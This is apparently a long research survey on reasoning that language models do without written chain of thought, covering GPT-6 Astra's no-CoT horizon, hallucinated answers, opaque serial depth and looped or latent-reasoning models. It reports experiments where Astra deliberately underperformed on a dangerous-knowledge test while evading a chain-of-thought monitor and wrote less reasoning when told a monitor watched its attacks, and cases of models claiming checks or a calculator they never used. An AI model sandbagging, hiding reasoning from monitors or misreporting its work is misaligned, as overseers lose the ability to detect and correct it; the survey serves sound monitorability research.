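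AISI warned that it had little time for the work and that test problems might have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate the estimate. Greenblatt's experience with the well-known contests shows how large the inflation can be.

Other tests suggest that contamination is not the whole explanation. The table shows what percentage of immediate answers were correct on some of the *Think Fast* benchmarks, as reported in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*.

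| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
| Harder visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1 | 55 |
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Contest mathematics | 39 | 77 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 64 | 89 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| Crosswords | 14 | 24 |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3 | 15 |

Astra was given a different prompt from GPT-5.5, which helped it, and had one attempt per question while GPT-5.5 had eight. These differences are too small to explain an increase from 1% to 55%. Remembering answers to contest problems would not help with chess or visual puzzles, though a developer's training data could contain those too. Astra also followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake.

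With 500 filler numbers, Astra's score on contest mathematics rose another 12 points, to about 89%. The problems appear to be nearly the same set that Greenblatt used. Opus 4.5 scored 91% on that set when it could write up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. So on these fairly easy problems, Astra did almost as well without written reasoning as a leading model from ten months earlier did with it.

Converting these scores into a task length is difficult, because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks and few of the tasks are long. A straightforward fit gives two and a half hours. Adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours that Astra always fails, lowers this to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra has nearly mastered gives 9 minutes. One commenter objected to the imaginary failures because they determine much of the result. The researchers replied that it would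 be very surprising if Astra could do a 32-hour task without written reasoning, and that including even one benchmark of such tasks would lower the median estimate from 7.2 hours to 1.6. Their own guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

AISI's later and broader study, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on 2 December, reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Astra reaches about 40 minutes on competition mathematics, while none of the models AISI had tested before it got beyond about six. Only Astra has made this jump so far. Part of the reason may be that it reportedly runs its layers more than once for each token.

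### Whether one pass is too weak to matter

A half-hour horizon on contest mathematics does not mean that a model can do half an hour of planning in a single pass. People do arithmetic slowly and one step at a time, while a transformer can do much of it in parallel, so the time a person needs overstates how many sequential steps the model has taken. Astra's horizon also varies too much between tasks for one number to describe what it can do without writing anything down. On the benchmarks that allow a separate estimate, it ranges from about 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in a record of another model's actions.

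These results do not refute the strongest form of the safety argument. Roger claimed that no single pass could find a plan to defeat humanity, and nothing Astra did without writing anything down comes near a task of that length. But the evidence is now against the broader conclusion many people would draw, that a model can do nothing worrying without writing it down. Ward and colleagues thought a horizon of three minutes might already be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction, or whether it was in a test. They expected horizons of about 25 minutes by 2030, which they thought would allow much more subversion. Astra probably reached that level in 2026, at least in mathematics.

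In one of OpenAI's experiments with Astra, researchers told the model to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. Its score fell from 85% to 69%. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught fewer than 11% of Astra's deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of those made by GPT-5.6 Sol. Choosing a wrong answer takes hardly any extra steps, so Astra could do it without writing about it.

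In another experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server and mentioned that a monitor would read its written reasoning. Nobody asked it to hide anything, but it wrote much less, and some of the successful attacks involved no written reasoning. A monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every attack.

The researchers also tested harder secret tasks by asking Astra to solve mathematics problems secretly while it did programming work. They chose problems on which it normally wrote between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor that could see everything it wrote and did always detected the secret work. OpenAI concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that don't require a chain of thought.

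An agent can also make thousands of passes in a working day, and a reader of the Astra estimates worried that it could plan a little in each one. A long plan would still need visible text or actions to carry intermediate results from one pass to the next, though these could look like ordinary work. The model can make a short decision again in each pass without carrying anything over.

Developers who rely on this boundary have to measure it again for each new model. They could not have detected the change between Sol and Astra from the layer count, and a forecast of it based on seven years of data was off by years.

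## Plausible answers when the computation does not fit

A model that can't finish a calculation in the passes it has must still output a next token, and the result usually looks like an answer. Long multiplication is a good example, even though it doesn't strictly require a deep network.

### Guessing the middle of a product

The product of 7,346 and 8,291 is 60,905,686. Some of its digits are easy to find. Since 7,350 × 8,290 is about 60.9 million, the answer almost certainly has eight digits and starts with 609. Since 6 × 1 = 6, it ends in 6. The four digits in between are much harder, because each depends on several smaller products and on carries from the right. A model that can't work them out is left with 10,000 possible answers that look equally likely.

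Training scores a prediction by the probability *p* that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is −log₂ *p* bits, so a probability of one half costs 1 bit and a probability of one in ten costs 3.3 bits. Suppose that each digit is one token and that the training text always continues with the correct product. The model could then handle the four unknown digits in several ways:

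| Prediction | Average loss, bits |
|---|---|
| All ten digits equally likely in each place | 13.3 |
| 91% on one favourite digit in each place, 1% on each of the others | 24.0 |
| Half the probability on "I don't know", the rest spread evenly over the digits | 14.3 |

Guessing all eight digits blindly would give a loss of 26.6 bits, so predicting the easy parts halves the loss. For the rest, the model does best by spreading its probability across the possible answers. Concentrating it on one answer would nearly double the loss, and giving probability to "I don't know" would add one bit, because those words rarely follow an equals sign.

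The even spread of probability accurately reflects what the model can't work out, but users see only one sampled digit in each place, which gives a number such as 60,931,506. Its length, beginning and end are right, but a number produced this way is wrong 9,999 times in 10,000. Always choosing the most likely digit would not help, because no digit is more likely than the others.

A little more computation makes the error harder to notice. The last two digits depend only on 46 × 91 = 4,186, so a model that can do this smaller multiplication will correctly end its answer in 86. Its loss falls to 10 bits, and five of the eight digits are now right every time, but the full answer is still wrong 999 times in 1,000.

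### Why later training can keep the habit

Developers could later train the model to admit that it can't do the calculation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that most current tests reward guessing instead. They also prove a general result about why models start guessing.

The proof uses a model that writes answers to judge them as well. An answer counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. A model that often misjudges answers in this way must also write wrong ones:

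errors in writing ≥ 2 × errors in judging − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

The error rate in judging is the share of mistakes on an equal mix of valid answers and random wrong ones. The ratio is small for questions with many possible wrong answers. The last term, δ, measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and the training text, and ordinary training on text keeps it small.

Kalai and colleagues apply this to questions that are too hard for any computer, such as decrypting a message without the key. If the cipher is secure, no efficient program can tell the true message from a random one. The error rate in judging answers then stays near 50%, so the error rate in writing them is close to 100%. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but if its training text always supplied an answer, this would make δ large.

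Multiplying two four-digit numbers is not hard in this sense, since any computer can do it. But a model that can't multiply them in one pass also can't determine whether the product is 60,905,686 or 60,931,506, and the same inequality applies. In a similar example from Kalai and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK and answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

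Kalai and colleagues also argue that grading encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess at the product earns 0.0001 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so a model that maximizes its score will always guess. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit but may still rate "I don't know" below an answer that contains invented facts.

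They propose that each question should state a confidence level *t* and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then scores on average

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a confidence level of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper gives 2, apparently by mistake) and 9 points for 90%. For the product, where *p* is one in 10,000, a penalty of a thousandth of a point would already make it better to abstain.

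This works only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart showing that GPT-4's confidence in its multiple-choice answers matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards.

### Four causes of similar errors

A wrong answer in the right form doesn't show why the model failed. The model may have had too little computation, lacked a fact, failed to use a result it already had, or run out of room to write. Each cause has a different remedy, so it helps to change one thing at a time and see whether the answer improves.

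| Cause | Test | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too little computation | Vary the length of the task, then let the model write out its steps | Accuracy falls as the task grows, and written steps restore it |
| A missing fact | Put the fact in the prompt | The answer becomes right, though longer reasoning had not helped |
| A result the model has but doesn't use | Look for the right value in the activations, then restate it just before the question | The value is there when the answer is wrong, and restating it corrects the answer |
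| Too few written tokens | Raise the limit on reasoning | The model had reached the old limit, and with more room it gets the answer right |

A missing fact can produce errors that look just like the wrong product. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts, all in the requested format. No calculation could have produced the right date. Their theory predicts that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model trained only to predict text will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

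The tests can overlap. Writing out the steps gives a model more computation, but it also restates intermediate results close to where the model needs them, so an improvement could be evidence for either the first cause or the third.

The table also omits at least one common cause, a question's resemblance to a famous one. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) slightly edited 97 well-known puzzles to make them trivial. OpenAI's o1 solved 87% of the originals but only 60% of the easy versions. Too little computation can't explain this drop, because the edited puzzles were easier. o1 often failed because it followed the solution to the original. When the researchers reworded 64 of the easy versions without changing their logic, o1's score on these rose from 50% to 59%.

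### Results the model had but did not use

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "procedural hallucination" for a wrong answer to a question that can be answered from the prompt. In one test, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple" and, after hundreds of filler tokens, sets KEY2 to "banana". After more filler, the model has to give the value of KEY1. Small models with 2 to 3 billion parameters often gave the wrong value.

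The researchers trained a linear probe on these wrong answers. The probe is a simple classifier that reads the vectors after the model's last layer. For Qwen2.5-3B with 256 filler tokens, it identified the right value 74% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. Restating the right value every 128 tokens raised the number of correct answers with 1,024 filler tokens from 0 to 399 out of 400.

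These models only had to look up a value, so the experiment does not show that models often finish a calculation and then fail to report it. In the wrong sums that Brauer and colleagues examined, the total did not appear in the activations, which suggests that the calculation itself failed.

Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked models to count long rows of identical items. When rows were too long for six open-weight models to count correctly, a signal in the early layers still rose with the true number, though more weakly than for shorter rows. In the last layer, the signal fell as the number rose. The exact count could not be read anywhere in the models, so they still represented the approximate size but no longer the answer.

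### Answers that come too early

A model that runs out of tokens while reasoning may have to answer before it has finished. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, simulated this by stopping Qwen3-32B after the first tenth of its reasoning on 500 mathematics problems. They added the words "Therefore, the final answer is" and let it complete the sentence. It got 34% right, compared with 82% when it could finish. Across four set-ups, forcing early answers lowered accuracy by 41 to 62 percentage points.

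Two of the wrong answers show where a plausible number can come from. One problem asked for 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 and so on to −100, which is −50, and the model answered 50. Another defined *f*(*x*) = 2ˣ and asked for the square root of *f*(*f*(*f*(*f*(1)))), which is 256. The model answered 4, which is the intermediate result *f*(*f*(1)).

Wang and Zhu also let the model continue freely from the same point, eight times for each problem. On 70% of the problems, at least six of the eight continuations reached the right answer. They conclude that the model "knows" the answer before it can give it. But a free continuation lets the model keep computing, often for thousands of tokens. The model seems more likely to have answered 4 because it hadn't finished the calculation than because it couldn't express a finished result. To find out which, researchers would have to look for the final value in the activations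 at the moment they cut off the reasoning.

The distinction matters less to users than the form of the answer. None of the failures that Wang and Zhu examined was merely a formatting problem. A service that limits reasoning to save money can therefore return a neatly formatted wrong number with no sign that the model had to stop early.

### Work that the model describes but does not do

The counting study by Dai and Fan gives the most detailed view of what models write when they can't do a task. They gave 205 models a string such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many items it contained, making the string longer until the models failed. The median model stopped giving the exact answer at 50 items, and the best at 627. Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Accuracy dropped abruptly at each model's limit, and many answers beyond it were round numbers. Some were wrong by exactly 100.

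Counting identical items is an unusual task because written notes help little. A model can write "that makes 40", but nothing in the text marks which *a* was the fortieth. Across 77 models that could run with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on increased token use by a median factor of 224, while the median change in how far they could count was zero.

Dai and Fan then collected 1,728 answers together with the reasoning behind them. Of these, 697 were wrong. In 434 of the wrong ones, nobody could derive the final number from the visible reasoning. The failures took several forms:

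- In 57 cases, the model named a number before counting anything, and every later check agreed with it.
- In 47, it described a method of counting but didn't carry it out.
- In 125, it listed items until it reached a round total and stopped there, wherever the real string ended.
- In 96, its list ran on past the real end. One model counted to 1,000 before writing that this had been only a simulation.
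- In 140, it repeated nearly the same count until it ran out of tokens, sometimes after reaching the right number and abandoning it.

One model that had to count 37 items answered 36 and wrote that it had "performed multiple checks to ensure the accuracy of this count", though its reasoning contained no counting. Another gave up its count at 93 and wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. Of 80 correct answers beyond the models' usual limits, 30 came without any visible counting. The models may sometimes have read the number directly from their internal state, without using the text they wrote around it.

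Writing more didn't make the models count correctly. On counts beyond the models' limits, the median correct answer took about 2,100 reasoning tokens and the median wrong number about 2,700. Responses with no number took about 6,400, and nearly all of these ended at the token limit.

These figures cover only the text the models displayed. Some companies show a summary instead of the full reasoning, so a model could have done a count that was not shown. Dai and Fan also used a language model to help classify the text. Even so, the results are a reason for caution when relying on a chain of thought. A reader who sees "multiple checks" may believe that the model verified the answer, when it only wrote the kind of sentence that usually follows a check.

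In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic found direct evidence of this by tracing Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation on a problem that required the cosine of a large number. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no trace of the calculation in its activations. When the prompt suggested a final answer, the model worked backwards to a cosine that would produce it.

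They also traced how the model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the size of the sum while another computed the last digit, much like the easy parts of the product above. With two-digit numbers, these were enough to give the right answer, 95. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one.

Models also guess in tasks closer to real work. Malek and colleagues made simple tasks longer without making any single step harder. In one task, a model had to say which of four sets of true and false values made a logical formula true. With 16 variables, o1 was always right when the formula had up to four nested levels, but only 35% of the time when it had up to twelve. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. On the longer formulas, models looked for quick ways to eliminate options instead of working through them.

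In another task, models had to plan a trip through a network of cities within a budget. Some tried a few routes and answered that the trip was impossible. Others invented details that made their route satisfy the rules. With 20 cities in the network, DeepSeek R1 found a valid five-city trip in 55% of cases and a valid eight-city trip in 5%. A case counted as a success if any of five attempts worked.

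### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The best-known study of this kind is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on progressively longer versions of four puzzles. These were the Towers of Hanoi, a jumping-checkers puzzle, a block-stacking puzzle and River Crossing, in which pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat without any actor meeting a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is present.

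On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but close to the size at which they failed, they began to write less, although most had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure for Hanoi or the checkers puzzle did not help. Shojaee and colleagues took these results as evidence of a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

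Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that the tests were at fault. Malek and colleagues say that this reply began as a joke, and Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, but some of the criticisms were sound:

- **Impossible puzzles.** River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people. The researchers had marked models wrong for failing to solve it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) raised the same problem.
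- **Output limits.** At about ten tokens per move, a 13-disk Hanoi solution takes some 82,000 tokens, more than the 64,000 the models could write. Some models also stopped early by choice and wrote that they wanted to avoid an overly long answer.
- **The form of the answer.** When Lawsen asked for a program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, the models usually wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable percentages.

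In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, and the main result held. Models began to fail at Hanoi with seven or eight disks, which takes 127 or 255 moves and fits easily within the token limit. With eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40. Most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. Lawsen also accepts that the Hanoi failures came well before the token limit. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for a Hanoi solution, and no answer reached that limit.

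The tests in the table above indicate that the models knew the method, since they could write it as a program and did no better when the prompt supplied it. A hard limit on tokens explains only the failures on the largest puzzles. Most of the other failures were errors in carrying out a long list of simple steps, and the collapse may look more dramatic than it is. DeepSeek R1 solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles, which a steady error rate of about 0.7% per move would produce. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves, so the same error rate would give about 3% with nine disks and 0.1% with ten. A steady error rate does not explain why the models wrote less as they approached failure, or why they did so badly at River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples.

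Nobody seems to have published scores for the leading models of 2026 on Apple's own puzzles, but these models can take many more steps on similar tasks. In tests by Dai and Fan, Claude Sonnet 5 reliably followed a chain of 299 references from word to word. GPT-5.6 Terra was right 97% of the time when following a simple four-state machine through up to 320 steps. *LEAD* (2026), which returns to Hanoi and the checkers puzzle, still finds that models stay reliable over long solutions only if they split up the task.

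Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, built a harder test in which a model must find the many terms of a hidden formula one at a time from examples. To find the next term, it must work out and cancel the effect of every known term on each example. Each step therefore takes more work as the number of known terms grows, although it requires no new knowledge. Without tools, even GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 scored nearly zero once there were enough terms.

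### How well the remedies work

More reasoning helps greatly when the model can write down its progress. In one of Dai and Fan's tests, models had to track four objects through a series of swaps. Turning on reasoning let 12 of 13 models follow longer series, and the median model could follow 4.6 times as many swaps. With reasoning on, the same models could count only 1.07 times as far.

Reasoning models may also be better at recovering from mistakes. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) examined answers in which graders had found at least one error. On tasks where step-by-step work helps, reasoning models still reached the right final answer two to three times as often as ordinary models. But on LogiQA2, a logical reading test that depends more on recognizing patterns, ordinary models recovered more often and scored higher overall.

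Tools had the clearest effect. When Koplow and colleagues let models write and run code, accuracy no longer collapsed as the number of terms grew, even for small models. A program also solves the multiplication exactly. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to measure reasoning. That makes sense for their purpose, but a company that needs the right answer has no reason to exclude tools.

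The model still has to pass the right data to the tool. Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of identical items into a tool call. Both copied it perfectly up to a few hundred items and then began to drop or duplicate some. A program that receives the corrupted row will return the wrong number even though it counts correctly. Dai and Fan suggest giving the tool a reference to the stored original instead of having the model copy it.

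Checking an answer works best when the check doesn't depend on the model that produced it. Remainders after division by 9, found by adding up a number's digits, give a quick test for 7,346 × 8,291. The digits of each factor add up to 20, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the product must leave 2 × 2 = 4. The digits of the wrong answer 60,931,506 add up to 30, which leaves 3, so it fails. This test rejects about eight in nine random guesses, while running the multiplication in code rejects every wrong answer.

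Many tasks have no such test, so developers often compare several attempts. Wang and Zhu sampled continuations from several points in the reasoning and took the most common answer. This raised Qwen3-32B's score from 82% to 86% but required 72 calls to the model per problem. On these tests, when most continuations agreed on an answer, it was wrong in only 63 of 2,912 cases. Agreement is a much weaker sign of correctness within a single chain of thought. In the counting study, models sometimes "confirmed" a guess with two or three methods, each of which produced the number they had already written.

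The evidence is thinnest for training models to abstain. Kalai and colleagues give a scoring rule that would reward abstaining, but they don't train a model with it or measure how many false answers it would prevent. The birthday question showed that an instruction to abstain is not enough on its own. Someone also has to choose how confident a model must be before it answers. If the threshold is 90%, the model should withhold an answer that has an 85% chance of being right. That makes sense for a drug dose but would be irritating for a film title.

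## Measuring hidden depth, and models that reuse their layers

A developer who wants to limit how far a model can reason without writing anything down needs a way to measure that kind of reasoning. Counting layers is too crude, because "layer" has no strict definition and some models run the same layers more than once. In March 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a more exact measure called opaque serial depth, which is the longest run of serial steps a system can take without passing through something people can read.

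### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a network as a circuit. Each gate combines two numbers, for instance by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function to one number. They define the network's depth as the number of gates on the longest path through the shallowest circuit that gives the same outputs. They exclude extremely large circuits, because otherwise a giant table of answers could replace any network.

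They then mark the points in the computation that people can read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth between one readable point and the earlier ones it depends on. A longer chain of thought barely increases it, because every written token is a readable point.

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is impractical, so the researchers calculate an upper bound from the network as its developers built it:

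1. Start at a readable point and work backwards through the operations that produced it.
2. Count one step for each operation on one or two numbers. Count ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ steps for an operation that combines *n* numbers, such as a sum, because a circuit can add them in pairs.
3. Where several paths meet, keep the longest.
4. Stop on reaching another readable point.

Their example is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero.

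| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Replace negatives | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer (one input) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output (four inputs) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. If each hidden layer had 1,024 neurons instead of four, the total would be 25, because each of the two sums would take ten steps instead of two.

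The upper bound here is much too high. The network computes a function from one number to another, whose graph consists of straight lines joined end to end. The researchers' rules allow any such function as a single gate, so the network's true depth is 1. They acknowledge that the shallowest circuit in theory may have little to do with how a real system works, and suggest that decisions about real systems might consider only circuits that experts find reasonable.

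For Google's Gemma 3 models reading maximum-length texts, the bounds are 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The largest model has 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated these bounds by hand. They also published a program that runs in a few seconds but gives bounds about 28% higher, because it misses some shortcuts.

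Each layer contains many of these steps. Gemma 3 1B has 4,490 steps in 26 layers, or about 170 per layer, so its step count can't be compared directly with the 2,000 layers that Roger treated as a ceiling for models built before 2030. At 170 steps per layer, that ceiling would be about 340,000 steps.

### Whether mixture-of-experts models are shallower

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also conclude that mixture-of-experts models probably have less depth than dense ones, which use all their parameters for every token. Their evidence is a single comparison, in which the program gives 4,096 steps for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion parameters in use and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But their mixture-of-experts model has only 28 layers, while Gemma has 48. Scaled to 28 layers, Gemma's figure would be about 6,600. The researchers also used a text of 512 tokens for one model and the maximum length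 for the other, and Gemma has extra normalization steps in each layer.

The layer counts of released models do not support a general rule about whether mixture-of-experts models are shallow or deep. Kimi K3, with 93 layers, and Hy3-preview, with 80, are the deepest in the table of released models above, and both are mixture-of-experts models. Command A+ is also a mixture-of-experts model but has only 32 layers. In the Gemma 4 family, the mixture-of-experts model has 30 layers and the largest dense model has 60. Experts work side by side, so developers can add more of them with almost no increase in depth. Some build a shallow model this way, while others still use many layers.

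### What counts as readable

Opaque serial depth depends heavily on which points in the model count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from what appears at a point, and whether training shaped the output there to resemble human writing or to look good to people.

Redwood Research turned the test based on training into a stricter rule. A point in the computation counts as readable only if it meets three conditions:

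- The model first learned to produce material there that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- It can output only tokens whose meanings come from that training, with no added symbols or vectors.
- Nobody has changed the model to treat the tokens as another kind of data, such as a code for its activations.

This rules out training methods that treat the tokens as continuous numbers and adjust them to be more useful to later passes. Redwood considers such methods especially likely to produce something people can't read.

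Under the rule, a model's reasoning still counts as readable even if it turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning. Redwood accepts this because nobody can know before training how clear the text will remain. A low depth therefore means that long reasoning has to pass through tokens, but people may not be able to understand those tokens.

Redwood also allows more powerful gates. Each can turn two 32-bit numbers into one by any rule, so it can do several multiplications and additions in a single step. This gives Gemma 3 1B a depth of 1,954 instead of 4,490, although the model is the same. For a standard transformer, Redwood's approximate formula is:

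depth = layers × (4⌈log₂ width⌉ + ⌈log₂ length⌉ + 17)

The logarithms come from adding up long lists of numbers. In each layer, four of these sums grow with the width of the model and one with the length of the text. The 17 covers shorter sums and fixed operations.

For 60 layers, a width of 8,192 (2¹³) and a text of 131,072 tokens (2¹⁷), each layer takes 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86 steps, for a total of 5,160. A model with 15 layers and twice the width, which has the same number of parameters, comes to 1,350. The formula gives these figures for different uses of the 60-layer model:

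| What the model does | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Answers at once | 5,160 |
| Writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning first | 5,160 |
| Runs all its layers twice for each token | 10,320 |
| Takes 1,000 reasoning steps in vectors instead of text | 5,160,000 |

According to Redwood, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters in use, and Redwood expects it to double every three or four years if this continues. Running a model's layers twice would therefore increase its depth by as much as several years of growth.

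The measure can also count steps that do not matter. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a procedure that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers runs twice in each of the 61 layers, adding 12,200 steps to the model's depth. The procedure has no learned parameters and could not do any dangerous reasoning, so Redwood calls the high figure a flaw in its own definition.

### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer passes each token's vector through some or all of its layers more than once before it outputs the next token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, has 22 layers and runs them all twice. Raschka explains that the second pass uses the same parameters as the first but starts from the first pass's results. The model therefore performs 44 layers' worth of serial steps with 22 layers' worth of parameters.

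Looping could help with the question about the architect of the Sydney Opera House. If the name emerges too late in the first pass for the remaining layers to use it, the earlier layers can process it in the second pass, and the model does not have to write it down.

Reusing layers saves storage for parameters. Running 22 layers twice still takes about as much computation as running 44 different ones. It also takes as much memory for earlier tokens, because attention needs separate records for each pass. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing the records between passes, which halved this memory but made the model worse. A third pass improved the model slightly but made training slower and less stable.

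Other looped models use more passes. ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs 48 layers four times, for a total of 192 layer steps, more than twice as many as Kimi K3. A 3.5-billion-parameter model in a 2025 study by Geiping and colleagues had two layers at the start, four that it repeated and two at the end. The researchers varied the number of repetitions during training so that anyone running the model could choose how many to use. A token passes through 36 layers with 8 repetitions and 260 layers with 64.

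Scores on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose little after about eight repetitions, but school mathematics and programming benefited from more. In another 2025 study that Raschka describes, looping hardly changed how much information a model could store, but made it better at mathematics problems with several steps. Looping adds serial steps without adding parameters, so developers could still add steps under a cap on parameters.

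Estimates of how much computation looping saves vary widely. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*, cites studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. SMELT, a September 2026 study, made a stricter comparison between looped and standard models with about the same number of parameters, computation per token and memory for earlier tokens. The looped models needed an estimated 6.8% to 18% less training computation to reach the same prediction error. That saving would be valuable in an expensive training run, but it is far smaller than those Kahn cites.

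Developers have also not moved towards more loops. Nanbeige and SMELT both use two passes, fewer than Ouro or the model by Geiping and colleagues. Two passes may be the best use of computation at present, though these models are all much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

Written reasoning can add as many serial steps as looping. In a 60-layer model, a second pass through the layers takes about as much computation as writing one more token, and either one adds at most 60 layer steps. But a loop carries the whole vector forward, which holds far more information than a written token, and the model doesn't have to use passes on grammar. However, a model with a fixed number of loops runs them on every token, including easy ones, while a model that reasons in writing can limit extra writing to problems that need it. Some looped designs reduce this waste by learning which tokens need extra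 passes.

Looped models also avoid the loss of training efficiency that Roger expected from internal feedback. They feed results back only within the same position, so they can still train on all positions in parallel.

### Reasoning in vectors

Continuous latent reasoning goes much further. Instead of sampling a token, the model feeds the vector from its last layer back into its first, and it can repeat this many times before it writes anything. The best-known version is Coconut, which Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in 2024.

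Coconut had mixed results with GPT-2, a small, old model. With Coconut, the model solved about 34% of school mathematics problems, compared with 43% when it reasoned in text and 17% when it answered immediately. On a test that required finding a path through a network of logical statements, it scored 97% with Coconut and about 78% with written reasoning. Coconut may have done better on this second test because a vector can represent several possible paths at once, while a written step has to commit to one word.

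In latent reasoning, each vector step adds a full forward pass of hidden depth, so the total has no fixed limit. A developer can increase hidden depth just by letting the model continue for longer, whereas a standard transformer would need more layers or loops.

A model can also combine hidden reasoning with ordinary text. In the *Full-bandwidth transformer*, a design from August 2026, each new pass receives both the token just written and the last layer's vector from the previous pass. Tirosh and colleagues' small models used a similar channel to follow longer series of shuffles. The text remains visible, but the model can also carry results from one pass to the next without writing them as tokens. Redwood counts the whole hidden chain, so such a model would have a very large depth even if it wrote in readable English.

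In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, this design shortened the model's reasoning on mathematics problems, with equal or better accuracy. The reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions. They also did not check whether adding ordinary layers would have shortened the reasoning too, so the hidden channel may not have been responsible.

Memory can have the same effect over a longer period. If a system saves vectors from one conversation and uses them in the next, it can keep building on reasoning that nobody has read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the model's size and the length of the text are then not enough to bound the system's opaque serial depth. Groups of AI agents that exchange vectors could also build on unread reasoning. Redwood thinks developers should avoid building such groups even if they adopt deeper models, because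 a group could do far more hidden computation than one model.

### Whether people can read the hidden steps

Researchers have some ways to read what passes through a loop or a latent step. Brauer and colleagues, for example, used the logit lens to recover numbers from rows of dots. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether this could make Coconut's vectors readable, but count them as unreadable in their calculations.

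Looped models may be easier to read this way than other models of the same depth. If a model was trained with different numbers of loops, its state after each loop has to be usable for producing an output, so a monitor can convert that state into a token. In one informal test of Ouro, more than 95% of tokens were the same after every loop, so a monitor could focus on the few that changed. Many of the changes only affected wording, and the readout did not show why a token had changed.

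Each readout is also only a token or two, whereas a chain of thought consists of connected sentences. Ordinary English descriptions of activations are more informative, but they often get details wrong. Redwood points to work by Google DeepMind researchers, who could often interpret the hidden vectors of DiffusionGemma, a model that writes by repeatedly revising a whole passage. Redwood still doubts that such methods can fully replace written reasoning, and expects them to work less well on larger models and on models that reason at length in vectors.

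### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

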